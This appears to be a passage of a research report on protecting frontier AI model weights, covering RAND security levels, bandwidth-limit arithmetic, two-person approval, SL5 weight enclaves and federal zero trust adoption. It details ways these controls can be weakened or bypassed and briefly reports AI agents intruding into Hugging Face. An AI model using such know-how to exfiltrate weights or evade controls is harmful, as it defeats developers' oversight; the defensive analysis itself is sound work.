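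Engineers who need to run their own code can use a server that accepts plenty of input but releases very little output. For work that needs full access and large outputs, RAND suggests an isolated room whose computers have no outside connections, and where nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. The room's security relies on people being unable to take much information out in their heads or on paper.

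RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the limited-output servers, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies of the weights. These limits would disrupt existing work because many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers, currently give users full access to the weights.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval means that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. Under RAND's SL3 measures, a request to copy a model to a new data centre would go roughly as follows:

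1. An engineer submits a request that names the model, the destination and the reason.
2. The system checks that she is one of the few people allowed to make copies.
3. Other authorised people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, review the request and approve it from their own accounts.
4. Security staff examine the request before anything happens, which may add a significant delay.
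5. The system makes the approved number of copies, keeps them under the same access controls and records what it did.

RAND applies a similar rule to security-relevant code, where changes need at least two approvals. It warns that the rule is worthless if someone can bypass it, for example by using a command that forces a change through or by opening the files directly.

Cryptography can make two-person approval harder to bypass. In a split-knowledge scheme, one person holds a random number and another holds the number that must be combined with it to produce the decryption key. An intruder who takes over the approval software still needs both numbers to decrypt the weights.

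The number of people who can authorise copies of the weights matters as much as requiring a second approval. Suppose 20 people can authorise copies, and an attacker has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of compromising each of them, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 64% chance of controlling enough people to authorise a copy if one approval is required, and a 26% chance if two are required. With only five people in the group, the chances are 23% and 2%. In this example, cutting the group to five helps slightly more than adding a second approver, and doing both helps far more than either alone.

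Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company restricts access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a restriction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Two-person approval also does little about a program that already has permission. A training job reads and writes checkpoints continuously, so nobody can approve each operation.

### How a bandwidth limit works

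To limit outgoing bandwidth, the operator sends all traffic from the machines that hold the weights through a device that counts it and holds back anything above a set rate. Incoming traffic can stay unlimited, so engineers can still send in code and data. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting.

The time needed to steal model weights is their size in bits divided by the permitted egress rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which take 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second. RAND gives a much stricter example of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a terabyte would take about 285 years.

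A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte of weights. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND points out that models still perform decently with 4-bit weights, so a thief could round each weight to 4 bits and take a quarter of the data. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and perhaps 25% of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

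| What the thief takes from a one-terabyte model | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (1,000 GB) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| A 4-bit copy (250 GB) | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 18 years |

RAND therefore advises operators to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size.

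At the faster rates, the limit helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours after an important alert. In that time, a thief could take two full copies of a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second, but only about 25 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, long enough to take 270 gigabytes at 10 megabits per second, which is more than the 4-bit copy. A 10-megabit limit is therefore useful to a company that watches its alerts at weekends and acts on them. At 400 kilobytes an hour, detection matters much less, because the model would be obsolete long before the theft was complete.

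### What weakens the limit

The limit has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. If a cluster has ten and each allows 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses them all can take a terabyte in about 22 hours.

Individual allowances add up in the same way. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. One account would need 83 years to extract a terabyte, but all 50 together would need 20 months, or five months for the 4-bit copy. At that rate, 60% of a one-terabyte model could leave each year. RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1% a year, so an operator who adopts the quotas also needs a much lower overall limit.

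Legitimate output can also be too large for a strict limit. If a hypothetical public service sends its customers 4 megabytes (32 megabits) of text a second, its egress limit has to be at least that high. A thief who replaced all of that text with weights could take a terabyte in under three days. Customers would notice, however, so the thief would have to hide a smaller amount in ordinary-looking answers, which would be slower but harder to detect.

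Developers sometimes need to move whole models, for instance to a new data centre. That would take more than a week at 10 megabits per second, so they need an exception to the limit. An intruder who can create or imitate an exception isn't slowed by the limit, which is why RAND requires several people to approve each copy.

Network limits don't stop somebody from walking out with the data. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. RAND's measures against this include searching the premises for unauthorised devices at SL3, banning devices near the weights at SL4 and supervising everyone at SL5.

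Egress limits also protect only large secrets. Thiergart points out that a valuable improvement to a training method may be a couple of lines of code, which would pass through any of these limits almost at once. According to RAND, rate limits may also stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about whether egress limits are worth having. Some considered them extremely useful for prevention and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The arithmetic partly supports both views. Limits strict enough to work without relying on detection are plausible for a cluster that only trains models and reports summaries, but much less so for one that serves the public or supports many researchers.

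### The SL5 Standard and its weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, turns RAND's top security level into specific requirements. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, came out in March 2026. It acknowledges senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but includes a disclaimer that this doesn't imply endorsement.

They assume the attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state support. They mainly want to protect a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help.

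The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to adopt all of this now. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, gives a target of three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft therefore concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

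The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several buildings, including offices far from the data centre. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them, such as training and inference systems. Each enclave must fit within one building, and no two enclaves may connect directly over a network.

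Only code that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. A hardware limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent the theft of weights even if every other measure fails and nobody detects the attempt. Operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them a "custodian" with the highest of five internal clearance levels.

The requirements for accelerators are stricter than those described earlier for ordinary clusters. Accelerators must verify one another's identity before they exchange data, and encrypt what they send. They must also stop their host server from reading their memory, even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. Today's confidential computing only partly provides this protection, and Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for it.

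Buildings follow US rules for rooms where staff handle classified intelligence. They have shielded walls and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and they contain no wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need shielding that cuts the power of their radio emissions to a ten-billionth, because a state could otherwise extract information from the emissions.

The draft sets no figure for the bandwidth limit. Each organisation is to choose its own according to the size of its models and the threats it faces, and the thresholds are listed as an open question. A company's own security chief can certify its buildings, although the draft leaves open whether self-certification provides much assurance. The draft acknowledges the threat of AI systems that attack from within, but leaves measures specific to them for later. That gap looks more urgent since the July 2026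 intrusion, which came four months after the draft.

### What an engineer could do from outside an enclave

Suppose an engineer wants to find out why a model in training has started to give worse answers. She works on the SL5 Network in a secure office in San Francisco, and the model is in an enclave at a data centre elsewhere.

| What she wants to do | Under the draft standard |
|---|---|
| Try an idea on a less capable model | Allowed on the outer network; code without a full human review can run in a confined environment |
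| Ask the protected model questions | Allowed through an interface; the answers count towards the bandwidth limit |
| Change the training program | Allowed after testing and signing |
| Open a command line in the enclave and experiment | Forbidden |
| Copy a checkpoint to her own machine | Prevented by the bandwidth limit |
| Use a new dataset from the internet | Allowed after isolation and screening for malicious content |

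Her investigation would be slow. On an ordinary cluster, she could log in to a node, add a few lines of code to record what the model is doing, and see the results within minutes. Here, she would have to write the code outside the enclave and wait for it to be tested and signed. If it recorded the wrong thing, she would have to start again.

She also has to plan what leaves the enclave. Suppose she wants the model's internal values for 1,000 words of text, and the model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per word in each of its 100 layers (invented figures). Sending the resulting 2 gigabytes would take about 27 minutes at 10 megabits per second, but 208 days at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour. In practice, her program would have to analyse the values inside the enclave and send out only a summary, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend.

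An attacker who steals her credentials faces the same restrictions. The attacker could ask the model questions and perhaps submit malicious code, but would have to get that code past the tests and then extract the weights within the bandwidth limit. Code that passes the tests can still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. The draft suggests making the chips enforce an approved sequence of operations, but leaves open whether this is feasible for normal workloads.

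The rule on where people can access the SL5 Network seems hard to reconcile with the rest of the design. All access points must be in the most secure rooms, which only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort. Read literally, this means our engineer needs either a weight custodian's clearance or a custodian to escort her all day, even though she never touches the weights. That would be very difficult for a company with hundreds of researchers.

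### Links between distant sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, and the standard may rule this out. Thiergart and colleagues allow network links between buildings on the outer network if the traffic passes through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. They are unsure whether even this would withstand an attack by a state. Data transfers between enclaves that exceed the bandwidth limit have to travel on encrypted physical media.

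No bandwidth limit can prevent theft over a link while still letting two sites exchange gradients frequently for training, because gradients are about as large as the weights. If the sites exchanged 1 terabyte of gradients every 10 seconds (an invented interval), the link would have to carry 800 gigabits per second in each direction. An intruder who could send data out over that link could take the whole model in 10 seconds.

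The draft mentions one speculative alternative, in which the sites train separately and exchange gradients once a day by courier. Ordinary training, at one exchange every 10 seconds, would exchange them 8,640 times a day, so developers would need a quite different training method. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance links as one of their three main open questions and invite evidence that would change the requirement.

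### Time, cost and government help

The strongest reason to start early is that some parts can't be added later. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design for manufacture, which is years before a developer can buy the chip. Radio shielding and secure entrances are much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines. A company that waits until it needs SL5 could therefore be unable to reach it quickly, however much it spends.

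Even the planned date for SL5 may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues most want protection in place once there are automated AI researchers, and they cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have them by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI research will likely reach that stage before anyone achieves SL5 unless there is a change of course.

One objection is that these measures would slow research. RAND found that the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those its experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. In 2025, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long, and that engineers don't want to move to data centres in the desert. The standard addresses some of these concerns by allowing remote offices and private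 vetting, but it acknowledges that private vetting may be too weak against a state. Nobody has yet measured how much the enclave rules would slow research.

The standard contains no cost estimate, and the only public one seems to be Nevo's. He writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions" of dollars. He doesn't say how many facilities that covers, or how much of it pays for security rather than for the chips and power that any large AI data centre needs, so the extra cost of SL5 is unknown.

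The sources agree more about the need for government involvement. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo argues that companies won't pay for it themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind rivals if they invest alone. He wants the government to own facilities that public-private partnerships would run, and US intelligence and military agencies to lead quarterly attack exercises. The sources' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nevo helped write the RAND report and the task force builds on it. A sceptic could also object that a plan which depends on several agencies, chip makers and competing companies has many ways to fail.

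Nevo's more modest proposal is to start with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train them. These could protect a model found to be dangerous after training, and would show how much the security measures cost and how much they slow people down. They wouldn't show whether anyone can train a frontier model under the same rules. Training is where the bandwidth limit and the ban on interactive work would cause the most difficulty.

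## What adoption has cost and achieved in the US government

The US government has been adopting zero trust since 2021. Because its auditors publish their findings, its experience is the best public record of what the change involves for a large organisation. Most agencies now have plans and many have the tools, but there is no reliable figure for the total cost and little public evidence of how well the resulting defences withstand an attack.

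### Three programmes and where they stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 gave agencies 60 days to plan a move to zero trust, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022). In January 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set specific goals in memorandum M-22-09. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) gives the aim as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", so even full compliance was meant to be only a start. FedTech's *OPM, GSA, SEC Provide Updates on Zero-Trust Plans* (2024) explains that civilian agencies had until 30 September 2024 to introduce measures including multifactor authentication, tools that detect attacks on individual computers, and encrypted network traffic.

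That deadline passed two years ago, and the work continues. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies defend their networks. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Greg Bird, an official at the agency, said in November 2026 that 90% of the largest agencies had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way to an optimal level. Having begun implementation is a modest standard this long after the deadline.

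The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, was less positive. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) assessed the plans of 22 civilian agencies, not their defences. Five agencies had addressed all the selected guidance by August 2026, and GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17. FedScoop's headline, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, is therefore a misreading.

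The quality of an agency's plan may not match the strength of its defences. The Department of Transportation is one of the five that passed, yet Bird's example of old technology delaying zero trust was the department's own Federal Aviation Administration. The Department of Health and Human Services received six recommendations, partly because it has no central plan, but its Medicare agency has been a leader in zero trust for several years, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Strategies Help Federal Agencies Improve Visibility and Control* (2026).

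The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, has its own programme. Its October 2022 strategy divides zero trust into 152 activities, such as inventorying user accounts. The department expects to complete 91 of them, its "target level", in fiscal year 2027 (which ends on 30 September 2027), according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The advanced level is due by fiscal 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*. For operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, the Department of War's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gives only notional dates of 2030 and 2033.

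Progress towards the 2027 deadline is uneven. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*, GAO reported in September 2026 that 12 of 18 major business IT programmes were using zero trust and three of the other six planned to adopt it. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* describes all six as having no plans to meet the deadline. A year earlier, GAO (2025) found that four of 24 programmes had no such plans. By MeriTalk's account, the share without plans therefore doubled from 17% to 33%, but GAO reviewed a different number of programmes each year, so this doesn't prove that any programme regressed. Bird said that 20 of 24 programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. Those 20 match the number left after subtracting GAO's four programmes without plans, so he may have been counting plans as adoption.

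Checking the results could also become a bottleneck. The department has only two approved assessment teams, though it is working to add more. One large Navy service needed two months of preparation and a month of testing. If each assessment occupied a team for one month, the two teams could complete 24 a year, and the department has 45 components that need their own plans.

### What is known about the money

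Agencies had to pay for the first years of M-22-09 from existing budgets or apply to a central modernisation fund. The Office of Personnel Management, which holds data on about 13 million federal employees, retirees and relatives, received $9.9 million from that fund and used part of it to hire specialists. This award is not a measure of the full cost of the work.

*Inside the Pentagon's $977M Zero Trust Transformation* (aarondsilva, 2026) gives a figure of $977 million for the Pentagon, but it is a personal blog post, which is weak support for such a large number. The 18 programmes in GAO's review planned to spend $10.3 billion over three years, but this covers all their work, not just zero trust. An exact total for zero trust may be impossible, because when an agency replaces an old payroll system with one that includes modern login, somebody has to decide how much of the bill counts as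 zero trust.

Estimates of savings are even less reliable. In a 2021 study that Microsoft commissioned, the research firm Forrester estimated a 92% return over three years from Microsoft's zero trust products. The estimate is for an imaginary company based on interviews with Microsoft's customers. No federal audit has confirmed a similar return.

### Old systems, missing inventories and too few people

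The systems in GAO's review are 18 years old on average. Applications that old often check passwords against their own list and can't use a modern identity service for logins. The agency then has to rewrite the application, put a proxy in front of it or grant an exception. The Defense Department has thousands of applications, which have been modernised at different rates. Technical debt (upkeep that organisations have put off) was the biggest obstacle to expanding Thunderdome, the department's shared zero trust system, according to GovCIO's *DISA, Navy Progress in Zero Trust Implementation Goals*.

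Many organisations also don't have a full list of what they own. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) found that four of 11 components had inadequate plans, including one that hadn't submitted a plan. One reason officials gave was that they first had to identify all their IT assets. GAO told several civilian departments to finish identifying the people and programs that request access to their systems. One of them was the Department of Energy, whose laboratories run some of the largest American supercomputers. A senior Pentagon IT official complained of having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*.

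Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and money. CISA lost many people in recent years, and Bird acknowledged that this had reduced its help to other agencies. In a separate review of five departments, GAO found that only Homeland Security had implemented nearly all the recommended practices for managing its cybersecurity workforce. None of the five had checked whether its efforts to solve problems such as recruitment were working.

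Overlapping products add to the work. In its report for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon's independent testing office listed six approved systems for managing identities. In December 2026 the department was still trying to consolidate several of them, as well as several systems that control administrators' access. If a person has accounts in three such systems, responders must revoke all three, because an intruder can keep using any account the responders miss. The same official asked suppliers to help the department use what it had already bought instead of selling it more.

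The controls that would do most to contain an intruder are often the least complete. CISA runs a programme that supplies agencies with monitoring tools, and officials at 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they hadn't fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection capabilities. Several blamed a lack of guidance.

### How CISA's maturity model scores progress

CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. An agency rates itself as traditional, initial, advanced or optimal in each pillar. For login, an agency reaches the advanced stage with phishing-resistant authentication and the optimal stage when it also validates identity continuously. For networks, an agency moves from a few large zones towards a separate boundary around each application.

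The model is useful for planning because it shows an agency what to build next. CISA's zero trust lead said in 2024 that the aim of collecting agencies' plans was "not to grade agencies", according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades*. But the scores are missing for some of the most important systems. Of GAO's 22 agencies, only 13 had documented the maturity of all their high-value assets and high-impact systems, while six had done so for some and three for none.

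A high score also doesn't measure resistance to attack. Suppose an agency gives security keys to 190 of its 200 administrator accounts. It is 95% finished and may deserve a better rating, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten accounts can still get in with a stolen password. An agency can also get credit for having a control that is badly configured or produces alerts nobody reads. Bird made the same point when he urged agencies to "start proving that they actually work".

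The Pentagon's count of activities has a similar weakness because it weights all 152 equally, although an intruder may need only one gap.

### Flank Speed and Thunderdome

The Navy's Flank Speed, a cloud service for email, documents and collaboration, has the best published result. It runs on Microsoft's products and has more than 560,000 users, according to PEO Digital, the Navy office in charge of it. In spring 2024 it passed all 91 target activities, three years early, and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

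A purple team carried out the assessment, with attackers and defenders working together to check whether each control responded as it should. Because the defenders knew about the test, it is weak evidence of how long an unannounced intruder would last. Microsoft, whose products Flank Speed is built on, was also one of the assessors. The Navy's account gives only the totals, without naming the advanced activity that Flank Speed missed or describing what the attackers reached, how long they took or what stopped them. The published evidence is too thin to support the Pentagon zero trust chief's claim that the result showed these defences "work very effectively" against the latest attacks.

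DISA, the agency responsible for Thunderdome, reports a score of 152 out of 152 for it after tests by red teams (authorised attackers) and outside parties, according to AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward*. The testing office, DOT&E, is more cautious. *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, the section of its fiscal 2024 report that covers Thunderdome, says that only one of the projects DOT&E follows, a classified version of Microsoft's office software, had a realistic test that year. DOT&E therefore couldn't judge whether the others would survive a cyberattack. The section doesn't mention Flank Speed.

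DOT&E concluded from its fiscal 2022 exercises that even partial zero trust could help commands keep working through an attack if well-trained, experienced defenders supported it. That condition is hard to meet because the government is short of such people.

In December 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) covered a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform. The breach may soon provide harder evidence about the programme. A single breach can't show whether zero trust reduces the number of intrusions or the damage they cause, but an account of what the intruders could and couldn't reach would be more informative than another count of activities.

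### What CISA's red teams reached

CISA's red teams attack organisations with permission and publish reports on the attacks without naming the organisations. Three of these reports, from February 2023, July 2024 and November 2024, describe how far the testers got.

| Target | Way in | What the testers reached | What the defenders noticed | What slowed the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Phishing at two sites | Several sites, and machines next to sensitive business systems | Nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response | A second login factor on one sensitive system; lack of time on another |
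| Federal civilian agency, 2023 | An unpatched web server and, separately, phishing | The whole Windows network, its most sensitive systems and an outside partner | Nothing for about five months | Lack of credentials for the Windows network |
| Another infrastructure organisation | A back door left over from an earlier security test | The whole Windows network and several sensitive business systems | Some early activity, but they acted too slowly | Very little, because there were too few barriers in the network |

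The federal agency's case shows how segmentation depends on credentials. The testers took full control of a group of servers that ran Solaris, an older operating system, but could not move from there to the Windows network because they had no credentials for it. They got into the Windows network separately, by phishing, and found an administrator's unprotected credentials, which gave them access to all of it. The boundary between the two parts had held until then, as the boundaries between 50-node segments would until an intruder found a key that worked in all of them.

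In the 2022 exercise, a second authentication factor stopped testers who had already moved freely between sites. The organisation's staff did not detect them, although CISA described its security as mature. This is good evidence for requiring a login at each sensitive system, rather than only at the edge of the network, and for assessing an organisation's ability to detect intruders separately from the maturity of its security.

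Three organisations are a small sample, and CISA did not choose them to compare zero trust with older designs. The exercises show which controls obstructed skilled attackers, but not how much a complete programme would reduce the damage. They also suggest how long defenders may take to respond. In five months, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second could copy a one-terabyte model 16 times. Defenders may be slow even after a warning. The federal agency took more than two weeks to patch its web server after the testers reported the flaw.

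### CISA's steps for microsegmentation

In July 2025, CISA published *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust*, a planning guide that recommends working in phases instead of dividing a whole network at once. For a hypothetical payroll system, the sequence would be roughly this:

1. List the assets. The agency records the payroll servers, the database, the accounts that use them and the person responsible for each.
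2. Map the dependencies. Staff collect traffic records and ask the owners about them. They might find that payroll sends files to a bank every night and that a forgotten reporting tool reads the database.
3. Set the rules. The agency allows only the connections it can explain, for example from the payroll program to its database, and plans to refuse the rest.
4. Observe. The rules run without blocking anything, and staff investigate each connection that they would have refused.
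5. Enforce. The agency turns on blocking, keeps a quick way to undo it, and moves on to the next system.

The fourth step prevents most of the outages, but its length matters. An agency that observes traffic for 30 days has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a payroll task that runs once a quarter. If it misses the task, the task fails some weeks after enforcement begins, when people may no longer suspect the new rules. Agencies therefore still need to ask the owners what a system does, even when they have traffic records. Google dealt with the same problem partly by letting users of its migration monitor switch the blocking off.

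Bird also recommends starting with an inventory and advises agencies against automatically putting identity controls first. CISA has since issued a wider series of guides called "The Journey to Zero Trust", according to Bordoloi (2026).

### Which costs a training cluster would share

An AI developer would still have to make the inventory. The nodes of a new cluster are easy to count because they have just been bought, but management controllers, service accounts, storage keys and AI agents are harder to list. Hugging Face's workers could read a secret that led to dozens of other systems, and an inventory of machines alone would not have included that secret.

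Dependency mapping should take much less work for a training cluster. A network of 1,000 servers has 999,000 possible connections, counting each direction separately, and if every server does a different job, staff may have to consider a large share of them. A training cluster has perhaps six kinds of machine, such as compute nodes, storage servers and login nodes, so rules written by kind need to cover only 36 combinations, including connections between machines of the same kind. Separating jobs still needs rules that change whenever a job starts, but the scheduler already records which nodes belong to which job and could supply the list.

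The head of the Pentagon's IT agency makes a related argument for uniformity, saying that the department can't move at the necessary speed without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Uniformity also creates a risk, because a flaw in the standard system image would affect every node that runs it.

Flank Speed somewhat supports the case for building the controls in from the start. The Navy had already moved some people to an earlier cloud platform before abandoning it for Flank Speed, according to GovCIO's *How the Navy Is Scaling Zero Trust With Flank Speed*. The new platform met the target years before the deadline. But ready-made controls suit email and document sharing far better than model training. A new cluster can also contain old designs, such as Slurm's shared MUNGE key or a file system that accepts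 whatever user ID a node sends. These would need the same proxies, replacements or exceptions as an 18-year-old payroll program.

Exceptions take up staff time for as long as they last. If a cluster had 150 of them and someone spent an hour reviewing each one every quarter (invented figures), the reviews would take 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. Most developers can spare the time, but the reviewer has to understand both the research and the network, and few people understand both.

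Researchers at an AI company would probably notice the change more than most office workers. The Medicare agency found it particularly difficult to manage access for its many internal and outside developers, who were used to wide-open networks. It now gives them access only to specific applications or segments, and they can no longer set up their own cloud environments as freely. An AI company that imposed the same restrictions would need to provide approved environments quickly, or its researchers would have a strong incentive to get around the controls.
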